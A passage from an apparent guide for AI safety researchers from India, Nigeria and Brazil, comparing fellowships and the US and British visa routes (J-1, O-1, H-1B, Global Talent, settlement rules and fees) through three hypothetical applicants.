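People can avoid some delays by renewing an old passport before they apply to any fellowship. ERA, for example, requires a passport valid until 26 September 2027, six months after its programme ends, with a blank page for the visa.

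### Impact Academy's answer to visa delays

In 2024 Impact Academy, which runs fellowships for people around the world, offered three to six months of paid, in-person research at a partner organisation through its Global AI Safety Fellowship. The partners included FAR.AI, Conjecture, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the British government's AI institute. To make visa delays less of a problem, Impact Academy promised that affected fellows could work from its shared offices in "global AI safety hubs". Fellows who did well could hope to stay on with their host full-time.

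The shared offices may have been less useful than they sound, because the call didn't list their locations and a desk in London doesn't help someone who is waiting for permission to enter Britain. Letting each fellow agree a start date with the host was more helpful. Somebody whose visa took four months could start four months later without missing half of a cohort's programme. ScholarshipSet's *Global AI Safety Fellowship*, a listing on a scholarship site, asked for people who could start in February or March 2025 and said pay would depend on location.

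Impact Academy doesn't appear to have published how many fellows it placed, how many had visa trouble, or whether anyone used the offices. A little evidence about applicants comes from an organiser's report on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, about a camp in South Africa in November 2024 with 24 participants. A third of them applied for entry-level positions such as Impact Academy's and Anthropic's fellowships. All of these applicants passed the first screening, and 8% of the participants, or about two people, reached the later stages. The report doesn't give separate figures for the two fellowships or say whether anyone got a place.

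The idea still seems good, and an existing fellowship could easily copy the flexible start dates if its mentors were willing. But Impact Academy's version may not be available.

### Where Kavya, Emeka and Larissa could apply

Kavya can apply to nearly every programme in the table except Anthropic's fellowship, although GovAI is a poor fit for an engineer. She should apply to several, because Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants, and Häberli and colleagues put the rate for similar programmes at 1% to 5%. If she had a 3% chance at each of five programmes, and the results were independent, her chance of at least one offer would be 14%. The results aren't independent, though, since whatever puts off one selection panel will probably put off the next. Improving her application would therefore help her more than applying to a sixth programme.

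People with backgrounds like hers do get in. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* profiles 24 people, including a research engineer from Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds language models, and a student at Sharif University of Technology in Iran. ERA doesn't say what visas they had or whether they took part remotely. None of the profiles mentions a university or employer in Africa or Latin America. This could be because few people from those regions applied, they did worse in selection, or they couldn't come.

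MATS has a systems security track, and a half-time remote place would let Emeka stay in Lagos and perhaps keep his job. It would pay about $800 a week. He would have to be an exceptionally strong candidate and find a mentor who agreed to the arrangement, but MATS intends it for people with obligations like his to his wife and small daughter. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, also advertises a January 2027 Anthropic fellowship in AI security to its students, but Emeka lacks the work authorisation. Fellowships are occasionally held outside the hubs, such as the one in Cape Town described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

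MATS appeals to Larissa mainly because she could extend it beyond the initial 12 weeks. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply for another 6 to 12 months, with a stipend, housing and computing paid for. In recent cohorts, about 80% of the fellows who applied for the extension got it. They can do it remotely if their mentor agrees, so Larissa could spend three months in Berkeley and then up to a year in São Paulo, paid to study how safeguards fail in Portuguese. Her student group would be without her for only one term.

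## Getting permission to work in the United States

A foreign researcher with a fellowship offer still needs the US government's permission to enter the country. If MATS accepts Kavya, it can support her request for a J-1 visa, but an official at a US consulate in India will decide whether she gets it. For a permanent job, the employer usually starts by filing a petition, a formal request to employ a particular foreigner, with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). If USCIS approves the petition, a researcher abroad still needs a visa from a consulate, which belongs to the State Department.

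| Route | Who starts the process | What they have to show | Government fees | Time from offer to start | Common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-1 | The fellowship's sponsor, then the fellow | A suitable background, funding and a plan to go home | About $400 | Two or three months | The consulate doubts that the fellow will leave, or decides too late |
| Study, then work | The student | A university place, funding and a plan to go home | About $1,000 | The length of the degree | Cost, or refusal of the student visa |
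| O-1 | An employer or agent | National or international acclaim | About $700–$1,900, plus nearly $3,000 for a fast decision | Two to six months | Too little evidence |
| H-1B | The employer | A job that needs a specific degree, and a worker who has it | About $2,000–$4,000, before any six-figure charge | Six to 18 months | Losing the lottery |
| Green card | The employer, or in some categories the researcher | Depends on the category | About $2,500 | A year to more than a decade | Refusal, or a long queue |

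The fees are approximate and leave out lawyers, who often cost more than the government does.

### A J-1 for a fellowship

Only an organisation approved by the State Department can sponsor a J-1, so the sponsor may be a university or a specialist agency rather than the fellowship itself. The sponsor checks the fellow's background, funding and health insurance and issues form DS-2019, which records the dates, the place of work and the category of exchange. The fellow then pays $220 to register and $185 for the visa application, and attends an interview. A 2025 law added a $250 "visa integrity fee", so applicants should check whether their consulate has begun to collect it. Since September 2025 the State Department has told people to apply in the country where they live or hold citizenship, so Kavya can't normally avoid a long wait in India by flying to Dubai.

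The category matters more than most fellows probably realise, because it determines how long they can stay and when they can return.

| J-1 category | Who can use it | Longest stay | Limit on coming back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Students at foreign universities, and people who graduated within the past year | 12 months | May do another internship while they still fit the description |
| Trainee | People with a foreign degree and a year of relevant work abroad, or with five years of such work | 18 months | Two years outside the US before another traineeship |
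| Short-term scholar | Researchers and specialists on a brief visit | 6 months, with no extension | None of its own |
| Research scholar | People who come mainly to do research | 5 years | Two years before returning as a research scholar |

Kavya would probably come as a trainee and Larissa as an intern. A fellow who came for 12 weeks as a research scholar couldn't return in that category for two years, even though it allows stays of up to five years. A short-term scholar could return sooner but couldn't stay in Berkeley for a six-month MATS extension, because the total of about nine months would exceed the category's six-month limit.

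Officials must presume that anyone applying for a J-1 wants to stay permanently unless the applicant convinces them otherwise. Failing to convince them is a common reason for refusal. Refused applicants can't appeal, but they can pay to apply again. A letter from Kavya's employer granting unpaid leave would help, as would the fact that her parents live in Bengaluru. Her hope of working in the Bay Area one day makes her case harder, but it doesn't disqualify her if she intends to leave when the fellowship ends. Lying about that hope could keep her out permanently.

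Consulates have also reviewed the online presence of J-1 applicants since June 2025. *中国学生留美困局* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's Phoenix Television (凤凰卫视), explains that applicants must make their social media accounts public so that officials can read them. It also describes Lin Xiao, who had just finished a doctorate in China and been offered a three-year research post in structural biology in Michigan. Officials asked Lin for five more documents after an interview in Shanghai on 3 June, and Lin was still waiting when the report came out on 20 August, 11 weeks later. Kavya would have only ten weeks between her offer and the first day of MATS. A Chinese biologist may well face more checks than an Indian software engineer, but neither can find out in advance how long the checks will take.

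J-1 holders have to do most of their work on site. Under a State Department pilot scheme, sponsors can let them work remotely for up to 40% of the time, or two days in a five-day week. The department has renewed the scheme for limited periods, so fellows should ask their sponsor whether it still applies. The limit doesn't affect work Kavya does from Bengaluru before her visa starts.

Some J-1 holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. This is the rule that Kahn and MacGarvie used to study Fulbright scholars. It applies if the US or home government helped pay for the exchange, or if the State Department lists the person's field as one that their country needs. India and Brazil came off that list in December 2024. Private money from MATS therefore shouldn't trigger the rule for Kavya or Larissa, though a government grant could. People subject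 to the rule can request a waiver. They can also get an O-1 without one, but only by collecting the visa at a consulate abroad.

### Studying first

An American degree is a much slower route, but it leads to work authorisation without a lottery. The student needs a university place, proof of funding and an F-1 student visa, and faces the same questions about going home. Optional Practical Training (OPT) then lets graduates work in their field for 12 months. Those with science or engineering degrees can add 24 months if their employer meets certain conditions. Three years is long enough to enter the H-1B lottery several times, or to build the record that an O-1 requires.

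Doctoral students in computer science usually receive a stipend, while a master's at a private university can easily cost more than $100,000, including rent. Kavya would be paying mainly for the work authorisation, since she can learn a lot of the technical material online.

The route is also getting less predictable. Students could once stay for as long as their course lasted, but the government has replaced this with fixed terms, according to the Phoenix Television report. Someone whose doctorate overruns may need an extension. Shopifreaks' *New US visa fees are pushing frontier AI founders to build* (2026), a summary of an opinion piece by the investor Lex Zhao, mentions a proposed $100,000 charge on OPT, which about 419,000 graduates used in 2024. This is weak evidence, so anyone choosing a degree for the sake of OPT should look for the official proposal before paying a deposit.

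### The O-1 and the case of Zifan Wang

The O-1 is for people with "extraordinary ability". In science, this means national or international acclaim that has lasted for some time. A major international prize is enough. Everyone else must satisfy at least three of eight criteria:

- awards for excellence
- membership of associations that demand outstanding achievement
- press coverage of the person's work
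- judging the work of others
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- a critical role at a distinguished organisation
- high pay

Meeting three criteria is only the minimum, because the officer then considers whether all the evidence together shows acclaim. Reviewing papers for a conference counts as judging, but it is weak evidence of acclaim because thousands of people do it.

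Researchers can't petition for themselves. An employer or agent has to do it, and an agent can suit people with several part-time contracts. Collecting documents and letters from experts often takes a couple of months. For nearly $3,000, USCIS will respond within 15 working days, though the response may be a request for more evidence. The visa lasts up to three years and can be extended. It has no annual cap and doesn't require a home abroad. Spouses and children can come too, but can't work.

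The visa has become more popular as the H-1B has become less certain. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?* that immigration lawyers are warning people about social media hype and about services that promise to build a suitable profile. A bought award or a paper in a journal that accepts almost anything may do an applicant more harm than good. A safety researcher would probably do better to publish one good paper and request letters of support from people who have used it.

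Even after USCIS approval, a researcher can be refused the visa stamp needed to enter the United States. Zifan Wang, an AI scientist at Meta with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, had studied and worked in the country for about seven years when officials refused Wang an O-1 stamp during a visit to family and friends in China. *What is ‘genius visa’, held by Meta scientist denied US re-entry* (Gupta, 2026) reported the case on 28 January 2026, and Wang wrote that the refusal had happened the month before, so it was probably in December 2025. NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy* quotes Wang's announcement of a move from San Francisco to London, where Wang wanted to meet people "working on AI and AI safety".

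Wang said the problem was the visa stamp, although news coverage called it a denial of re-entry. People can live legally in the United States for years with an expired visa, and need a new one only if they leave and want to return. Officials gave no public reason for refusing Wang, so the case doesn't show how much nationality or field of research counted, and it may be unusual. Still, Kavya's budget of $2,000 a year for trips home looks optimistic. If she worked in Berkeley and her visa had expired, every visit to her parents would put her job at some risk.

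### The H-1B lottery

The H-1B is the ordinary visa for skilled jobs. The employer has to show that the job requires a degree in a particular field and that the worker has one, and must pay at least the official local wage. Kavya's computer science degree would qualify her for most engineering jobs, but the number of visas is limited. PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) puts the annual total at 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Employers register candidates in March, the government holds a lottery, and the winners can start in October. If an employer makes an offer in April, it has missed that year's lottery and the worker can't start for 18 months.

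Since February 2026, the H-1B lottery has favoured higher-paid and more skilled applicants, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), an account of a report by Congress's research service. Each candidate gets between one and four entries, depending on how their pay compares with local wages for the same occupation. This disadvantages nonprofits, because $150,000 may be an unremarkable salary for an engineer in San Francisco. The Department of Labor has also proposed raising the minimum pay for entry-level H-1B jobs from about the 17th percentile of local wages to the 34th.

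Universities, nonprofits with formal ties to them, and nonprofits that mainly do research can skip the lottery and petition at any time of year. Some AI safety organisations may qualify. For someone in Kavya's position, this exemption could be worth more than a higher salary, and she should ask whether an employer has it before she accepts an offer.

### The $100,000 payment

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed the proclamation *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025), which restricted the entry of H-1B workers for 12 months unless the employer paid $100,000, and directed DHS to apply this to workers outside the country. The payment applied to new petitions filed from 21 September, including those from the 2026 lottery, according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025). It generally doesn't apply to students already in the country or to standard renewals,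 according to The New Indian Express's *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). An AI company could therefore hire an Indian graduate from Stanford without paying the fee, but would owe $100,000 to hire Kavya.

The government's main argument is that employers use the visa to replace Americans with cheaper workers. A later executive order, *Enhancing Program Integrity and Interagency Coordination* (Trump, 2026), claims that H-1B workers earn at least $9,000 less than comparable Americans, and up to $20,000 less in industries that rely on the visa. The order also accuses outsourcing firms of fraud and of later moving the work abroad. The six largest such firms made over 25,000 lottery registrations in fiscal year 2026.

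Some of this may be true of outsourcing, but it has little to do with AI safety, where employers complain that they can't find enough senior people. Weighting the lottery by pay is a reasonable response to underpayment, but a flat fee is a worse one for this field because large AI companies can afford it and small research nonprofits often can't.

States with Democratic attorneys general challenged the $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas in Boston, and a federal judge struck it down on 8 June 2026 (NPR, *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100K fee on new H-1B visas*, 2026). The judge found it to be an unlawful tax. Only Congress can impose taxes in the United States, so the president's power to keep people out doesn't necessarily allow him to charge them for entry. Scott (2026), in *Federal Judge Strikes Down Donald Trump's $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, notes that the decision contradicted an earlier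 ruling by another federal court. Smith (2026), in *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s $100K H-1B Visa Fee*, quotes the opposing view that the president has "clear legal authority to restrict entry of any class of aliens".

The government asked an appeals court to reinstate the $100,000 H-1B payment during its appeal. The court refused on 24 July because the government hadn't shown that it was likely to prove its legal authority, according to *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (Mehta, 2026). On 18 September, Trump extended the restriction to 21 September 2027. The payment was still blocked after the extension, according to a Congressional Research Service report of 14 October cited by IANS. For now employers don't have to pay, but the government could still win its appeal.

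DHS has proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual cap (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 91 Fed. Reg. 54817, 25 August 2026).

| | Payment under the proclamation | Fee that DHS proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Indian engineer hired from Bengaluru through the lottery | Pays | Pays |
| Indian graduate already in the US, hired through the lottery | Generally exempt | Pays |
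| Researcher abroad, hired by a university | Pays | Exempt |
| Status | Blocked in court | Proposal; public comments closed on 24 September |
| End date | 21 September 2027 | None |

In this table, "pays" means the employer would owe the money if the measure were in force. The DHS fee would be added to all other charges, so an employer could owe $203,265 for Kavya if both measures were in force.

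DHS says the fee would recover the costs of the immigration system, including work by the departments of Justice, State and Labor. This rationale is meant to avoid the objection that defeated the proclamation, since the law lets DHS set fees to recover the cost of immigration services. But if employers filled all 85,000 places at that price, they would pay nearly $8.8 billion a year, much of it for work unrelated to their own petitions. Bloomberg News' *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026) covers the doubts about whether DHS has the power to set such a fee.

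The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also objects to the fee. Its *Comment to DHS's NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265* (Shen, 2026) cites DHS's acknowledgment that petitions for H-1B workers who would need a visa from a consulate fell by more than 90% after the $100,000 payment began. This suggests that most employers stopped hiring from abroad. The letter also cites research in which every 100 extra H-1B workers supported 183 more American jobs. The Chamber is not neutral, because its members want to hire these workers, but the 90% figure comes from the government. Over a three-year visa, the proposed DHS fee would add about $34,000 a year to the cost of a researcher.

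People who already have an H-1B also face changes. Deshbandhu (2026), a Hindi newspaper, reports on a proposal to stop officers from deferring to earlier approvals when deciding extensions. A researcher could then be refused an extension after three years in the same job.

### Alternatives to the H-1B

Citizens of some countries can avoid the lottery. Canadians and Mexicans in certain professions, including many engineers and scientists, can use the TN visa. Chileans and Singaporeans have their own quota under the H-1B1, and Australians have the E-3. All of these visas are temporary, but a Mexican engineer with a job offer is in a much better position than Larissa.

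Another option is to work for a company abroad first. After a year, the company may be able to transfer a manager or someone with specialised knowledge of its products to the United States on an L-1 visa. The L-1 has no lottery, and the holder's spouse can work. This route is useful only to people whose employer has an office in a country where they can already work, which rules out most safety nonprofits.

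### Green cards and the Indian queue

A green card gives permanent residence and the right to work for almost any employer. Most workers need an employer to petition for them, after showing that it couldn't find a suitable American. Researchers can petition for themselves if they have extraordinary ability (EB-1A), or if they have an advanced degree or exceptional ability and their work is in the national interest. AI safety is a plausible national interest, but researchers must also show that they are well placed to advance it.

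The EB-1A approval rate fell from 75% near the end of Joe Biden's presidency to 32% by mid-2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Visa category that paved Melania’s path to US citizenship sees ‘huge decline’* (2026). Political Wire's *Denials Soar for ‘Extraordinary Ability’ Visa Program* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation of the same trend. Weaker applicants could explain part of the fall, especially if profile-building services have persuaded people with weak cases to apply. But applicants are unlikely to have become so much weaker in about 18 months, so officers have probably become stricter. The figures don't cover the O-1, a separate visa with similar criteria.

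People born in India also face long waits for green cards. Congress allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for family members, and people born in any one country can generally have no more than 7% of them. That is roughly 9,800 for India, where far more people qualify. Indians in the advanced-degree category who reached the front of the queue in recent years had typically waited more than a decade. The EB-1A queue is shorter but still takes years. The limit is based on place of birth rather than citizenship, so becoming Canadian wouldn't help Kavya. Marrying someone born in Brazil might, because couples can often use either partner's country of birth.

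Many Indians wait for a green card in the United States by renewing their H-1B, which they can do beyond the usual six years once they are far enough along in the process. The proposal to end deference to earlier approvals would therefore hurt them most. They might face a new decision every few years until middle age.

Since May 2026, official policy has also pushed applicants to finish the process at a consulate abroad instead of inside the United States. This exposes people with American jobs to the kind of refusal that Wang received. The State Department can also halt consular processing, as in August 2026, when it temporarily paused immigrant visa appointments worldwide to train its officers.

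### Travel bans and the 75-country pause

Nationality can bar applicants before anyone considers their record. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country* counted 39 countries under full or partial restrictions on 1 September 2026. Restrictions also applied to people travelling on Palestinian Authority documents. The latest expansion, a December 2025 proclamation, put Nigeria under partial restrictions, which bar students and exchange visitors but leave most work visas open.

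| Visa | Full ban (for example Iran, Niger, Burkina Faso) | Nigeria | India and Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor (B-1 and B-2) | No | No | Yes |
| Student (F-1) | No | No | Yes |
| Exchange visitor (J-1) | No | No | Yes |
| O-1 and H-1B | No | Yes, but usually valid for a shorter time | Yes |
| Immigrant visa (for a green card) | No | No | Yes |

The ban doesn't cancel existing visas, and people with two nationalities can travel on the passport of a country outside the ban. A Nigerian with a British passport can still get a J-1. A student with only an Iranian passport could attend ERA's fellowship in Cambridge, if Britain admitted them, but not MATS in Berkeley.

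The government justifies the ban by citing national security and public health. It says that some countries screen their citizens badly, have nationals who overstay visas, or refuse to take back people the United States deports. It announced the expansion after an Afghan immigrant was charged with shooting two members of the National Guard in Washington. These reasons for caution apply to whole countries, regardless of an applicant's own record. Rights groups object that foreigners are entitled to due process.

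In January 2026 the State Department also stopped issuing immigrant visas to nationals of 75 countries, including Brazil, arguing that they were likely to depend on public benefits. The pause didn't apply to temporary visas, so a Brazilian could still get a J-1 or an O-1. In August a federal judge struck it down because it discriminated by nationality, which immigration law forbids, and because the secretary of state had exceeded the powers of the office. The State Department then confirmed that the pause was no longer in effect. The ruling left the 39-country ban in place.

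### Kavya's visit and job offer

Nothing in the law stops Kavya from spending 12 weeks in Berkeley. She would probably qualify as a J-1 trainee, India isn't under the ban, and MATS supports J-1 visas. She could still be refused a visa at her interview or get it too late.

Permission to take a job is much harder to get. Suppose a Berkeley nonprofit offers Kavya one on 13 April 2027, at the end of her fellowship. The H-1B lottery took place in March, so unless the nonprofit is exempt, she couldn't start until October 2028, and then only if she won the next lottery. An exempt nonprofit could petition immediately, ideally while she was still in the United States and could ask to switch from the J-1. If she went home first and the government won its appeal, the nonprofit could owe $100,000. Kavya should therefore ask about visas in February, though she may feel it's too early to discuss a job.

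She has no realistic chance of getting an O-1 yet. One paper from a fellowship would satisfy only one criterion. She would need a few more years of work that other researchers noticed, and a green card would take even longer.

In the earlier calculation, the visit added 12 percentage points to her chance of a hub job and needed to add about 8 to pay for itself. If visa problems ended half of all offers, it would add only 6. She might still want to go for the research and supervision, but she shouldn't count on earning the money back in California.

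### Emeka's two attempts

Emeka can't get as far as a fellowship interview. He is Nigerian and has no second passport, so he can't get a J-1 visa, however good he is at security. If MATS wants him, he will have to work from Lagos or somewhere else outside the United States.

A permanent job is possible in theory, because the ban leaves the O-1 and the H-1B open to Nigerians. His record might support an O-1 if he has found serious vulnerabilities, judged security competitions and held a critical role at a well-known company. Running security for a payments firm isn't enough by itself. An H-1B would be easier to qualify for, but he would have to be selected in the lottery. He would also need USCIS to process the petition, and in January 2026 it ordered officers to hold pending applications from nationals of countries under the ban. His employer's lawyer should find out whether that order still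 affects him before anyone spends money.

His wife probably couldn't work at first. Spouses of O-1 holders can't, and spouses of H-1B holders have to wait until the green card process is well under way. Deshbandhu reports that the government has finalised a rule ending the automatic renewal of those spouses' work permits. Nigerians can't currently enter as immigrants, so the family could have to live on one income for years.

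### Larissa's internship and a possible doctorate

Larissa has the easiest path to a fellowship. She can come as an intern if the fellowship starts while she is a student or within 12 months of her graduation. Like Kavya, she has to persuade a consulate that she will go home. The student group and a plan to spend the extension in São Paulo should help.

For a permanent job she faces the same lottery as Kavya, and she doesn't have the record for an O-1 either. But she is 24 and already does research, so an American doctorate is a more natural choice for her. It would pay her a stipend, give her time to publish and normally lead to three years of OPT. Brazilians also have a much shorter wait for a green card than Indians. The DHS fee could still make employers reluctant to keep her after OPT, and she would be away from São Paulo for at least five years.

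## Getting into Britain and other countries, for a job or a conference

Britain has no lottery for work visas and doesn't bar Nigerians, so with a job offer, Kavya, Emeka and Larissa are all more likely to get into London than Berkeley. The drawbacks are the cost, most of which a researcher has to pay before arriving, and a November 2026 reform that doubles the usual wait for permanent residence.

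### The British work visas

| Route | What the researcher needs | Longest stay | Application fee | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled Worker | A job with an approved employer, above a minimum salary | 5 years, renewable | £819 for up to three years, £1,618 for longer | Finding an employer that sponsors visas |
| Global Talent | An endorsement as a leader or potential leader, but no job offer | 5 years, renewable | £766 | Getting the endorsement |
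| High Potential Individual | A recent degree from a listed foreign university, but no job offer | 2 years, or 3 with a doctorate | About £880 | The list |
| Temporary Work (Government Authorised Exchange) | A placement on an approved scheme | 1 or 2 years | About £340 | Few programmes belong to a scheme |

The Skilled Worker fees, which took effect on 8 April, come from NHS Employers' *Increases to visa fees announced* (2026). Forsters' *Upcoming changes to Home Office fees from 8 April 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the Global Talent and High Potential Individual fees didn't change then. The government revised its list, *UK visa fees*, on 10 September, so the amounts may have changed and are worth checking before paying.

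The Home Office, which runs immigration, usually decides applications from abroad within three weeks of receiving the documents. An H-1B can take 18 months.

The temporary visa suits fellowships, and GovAI's three-month work visa is of this general kind. It's cheap because people who apply from abroad to stay for six months or less don't pay the health surcharge. A fellow on this visa who finds a sponsor can normally switch to a Skilled Worker visa without leaving Britain. Someone who came as a visitor has to go home to apply, which is a problem if the employer needs them within a month.

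According to the government's guide, *Skilled Worker visa*, applicants need a confirmed job offer and a certificate of sponsorship (the employer's record of the job), and they must apply again if they change employer. NHS Employers' *Skilled Worker Route* puts the general salary threshold at £41,700, but each occupation also has its own minimum, and the employer must pay whichever is higher. For software developers the occupational minimum has been above £50,000, which is a lot for a small nonprofit.

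That should soon get easier. Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’* reproduces the plans the government published on 28 October 2026. From spring 2027 the occupational minimum will fall from the median wage to the 25th percentile, though the general threshold will be updated too. The government also wants to give the most highly skilled workers up to six months to find a new job if their sponsorship ends. They usually have 60 days now, which is uncomfortable for someone whose salary depends on a one-year grant.

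The AI Security Institute also has nationality rules, because the civil service generally takes only British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans. India and Nigeria are in the Commonwealth, but Brazil isn't. Kavya and Emeka would still have to pass security checks, which can depend on how long someone has lived in Britain, so they should ask about clearance before starting the application.

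### Global Talent and its evidence

The Global Talent visa is Britain's counterpart to the O-1, with the large advantage that researchers can apply for it themselves. Once they have it, they can change jobs, work for several organisations or live on a grant. Winners of certain major prizes can apply directly, but everyone else needs an endorsement first. According to the government's guide, *Apply for the Global Talent visa*, the £766 fee consists of £561 for the endorsement and £205 for the visa, so an applicant who is refused endorsement loses only the £561.

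The endorsing body depends on the field. For research, it is the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering, the Royal Society or UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder. Academics can qualify through a senior appointment, a recognised fellowship, a grant from an approved funder, or a full peer review of their record. Alencar (2026), in *Private firms to recommend global talent visa picks for first time*, reported in August that over 100 companies would also be able to recommend people. The government chose companies that do a lot of research and development, so a safety nonprofit with eight staff is unlikely to be among them.

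People in technology apply to Tech Nation, which supports British technology companies. They send a CV, three letters from established people in the field and up to ten pieces of evidence. The evidence must show recognition as a leader or potential leader, plus two of the following: innovation, technical contributions to a company's products, published research, and work for the field outside the applicant's own job. *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology* says potential leaders will probably have less than five years' experience in technology, though they may have worked longer in another field.

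Emeka is the best placed of the three. A payments company is the kind of technology business that Tech Nation looks for, and a security specialist can cite published vulnerabilities, open-source tools or conference talks. Good security work that nobody outside the company knows about would probably not be enough. Kavya might qualify as a potential leader after a fellowship and a paper or two. Larissa would find it hard to pass a review by academics before she has a doctorate or similar research experience.

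The Migration Advisory Committee, which independently advises the government, examined the route in its *Talent routes review* (2026). It found that the route largely works and recommended only small changes, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*. The committee estimated that each person who came on the route in 2022/23 would add about £420,000 to public finances over a lifetime. But between 8% and 21% of them earned less than £12,571 in their second year. Some of these worked in the arts, and others may never have come to Britain. An independent researcher living on small grants could look much the same in the data, so anyone planning to live that way should watch for new income requirements.

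### Eighty-two universities

The High Potential Individual visa lets recent graduates of leading foreign universities come to Britain to look for a job. It would be ideal for someone like Kavya if she had studied elsewhere. *No Bangladeshi, other South Asian university makes UK’s 2026 HPI list* (2026) counts 82 institutions on the latest list, including 34 in the United States, six in mainland China and five in Hong Kong. No university in India, Africa or Latin America ranks high enough to qualify.

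The visa therefore goes to Indians, Nigerians and Brazilians who have already studied abroad. A graduate of IIT Bombay, which rejects nearly all applicants, doesn't qualify, but someone with an ordinary master's from a listed American university does.

A university must rank highly in at least two of three global rankings to get on the list. The same article gives the cut-off as the top 50, but this must be out of date. Three lists of 50 have 150 places, so at most 75 universities could appear on two of them. Times Higher Education's *‘High potential individual’ visa to expand to more universities* (2025) reported a plan to double an earlier list of 42 to about 84, which fits a cut-off of about 100.

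In the October 2026 budget, the government promised to widen the visa to graduates of the world's top 150 institutions. This could matter to Larissa if she is at the University of São Paulo, which has placed around 100th to 150th in two of the rankings in recent years. But *High Potential Individual (HPI) visa*, the official guide, tells applicants to use the list for the month when they got their degree. Unless the government backdates the change, Larissa could miss out by graduating a few months too early. This isn't a reason to delay her master's, but if her university lets her choose between two graduation dates, she could check which list applies to each.

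People can use the visa only once, within five years of their degree, and can't renew it. To stay longer, they need a sponsor or an endorsement.

### What three years in Britain would cost

The largest cost is the health surcharge, which pays for access to the National Health Service. Adults usually pay £1,035 for each year of the visa, all of it in advance. For Kavya, a three-year visa would cost:

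| | Skilled Worker | Global Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Application | £819 | £766 |
| Health surcharge | £3,105 | £3,105 |
| **Kavya's total** | **£3,924** | **£3,871** |
| Employer's certificate of sponsorship | £525 | None |
| Employer's skills charge | £3,960 | None |
| **Total for both** | **£8,409** | **£3,871** |

At $1.33 to the pound, Kavya would pay about $5,200 on either route. That is more than a fifth of the $24,000 a year she takes home in Bengaluru, and it would take her nearly five months to save. She would also have to pay for flights and a deposit on a flat. A Skilled Worker has to show savings of £1,270 unless the employer vouches for the worker.

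The same bill would be far harder for Larissa to pay. It comes to roughly a year of Brazil's standard federal grant for master's students, which rose to R$2,100 a month in 2023. On the Global Talent route she could ask for one year at a time, which would cut the first payment to £1,801, but she would pay the application fee again at each renewal.

Emeka would pay for three people. The surcharge is lower for children, about £776 a year, and a three-year Skilled Worker visa for the whole family would cost roughly £11,000. If he takes home $1,500 a month in Lagos, that is almost ten months' pay. But his wife could take nearly any job in Britain from the day she arrived, whereas in the United States she might not be able to work for years. If she earned £2,000 a month after tax, her pay would cover the visas in under six months.

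Many employers reimburse the application fee and surcharge, so applicants should ask before they accept an offer. A loan or direct payment would be better for those who can't pay upfront, since reimbursement after three months in the job is of limited use to them.

Koopman (2026), in *Britain to offer visa refunds to woo tech scale-ups*, described a British government plan to refund visa fees to fast-growing firms that hire from abroad. The scheme opened on 16 June, but only to certain industries (Jordan, 2026, *Visa Fees Reimbursement Scheme for Scale Ups*). An AI safety startup with customers might qualify. A research charity probably wouldn't, though charities and small employers pay a lower skills charge (about £480 a year instead of £1,320).

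### Ten years to settle

Settlement is the British equivalent of a green card. Most people on work visas could apply for it after five years, and leaders in their field could do so after three. The Home Office announced a new system on 2 November 2026 in *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK* (2026). The normal wait will be ten years, but it will be five for people who earn more than £50,271 and three for the highest earners.

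Salmon (2026), in *How earned settlement will affect UK research*, points out that many postdocs and technicians earn less than £50,271, the amount they would have to earn in at least three of the previous five years to settle after five. Doctors, nurses and teachers can settle after five years anyway because they work in public services, but most university and research staff can't.

Suppose Kavya has two offers in London, one from an AI company for £90,000 and one from a nonprofit for £46,000. She could settle in five years if she took the company job, but the nonprofit job would mean waiting ten and paying at least £5,175 more in health surcharges, plus the cost of extra visa renewals. The lower salary minimums from spring 2027 will help nonprofits hire people from abroad, but more of those people will then have to wait ten years to settle.

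Global Talent holders will probably still have a three-year path to settlement, though this hasn't been decided. The government has promised it to people who earn over £125,000 and to a "highest talent group" that it hasn't defined. It was waiting for the Migration Advisory Committee's review, which came out on 17 November.

Under the original proposal, a researcher's partner could have waited years longer than the researcher to settle. Now a partner who arrives at the same time as the researcher can settle at the same time, if they meet the other conditions, but a partner who comes later has to complete the full period. This gives Emeka's wife and daughter a reason to travel with him, even if it would be easier for him to go first and find a flat.

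The rules will also apply to people already in Britain, which upset many of them. The government says the reform is fair to people who contribute more and to the British public, and that nobody will have to leave. But permanent residents can change jobs freely or start an organisation, while someone on a sponsored visa depends on a sponsor for up to a decade. That dependence is a real disadvantage in a field with short grants and many new organisations.

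Nobody outside the government knows exactly when all this takes effect. The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee was still asking about the timing on 3 December (*Earned Settlement*, 2026).

### Canada, Germany and France

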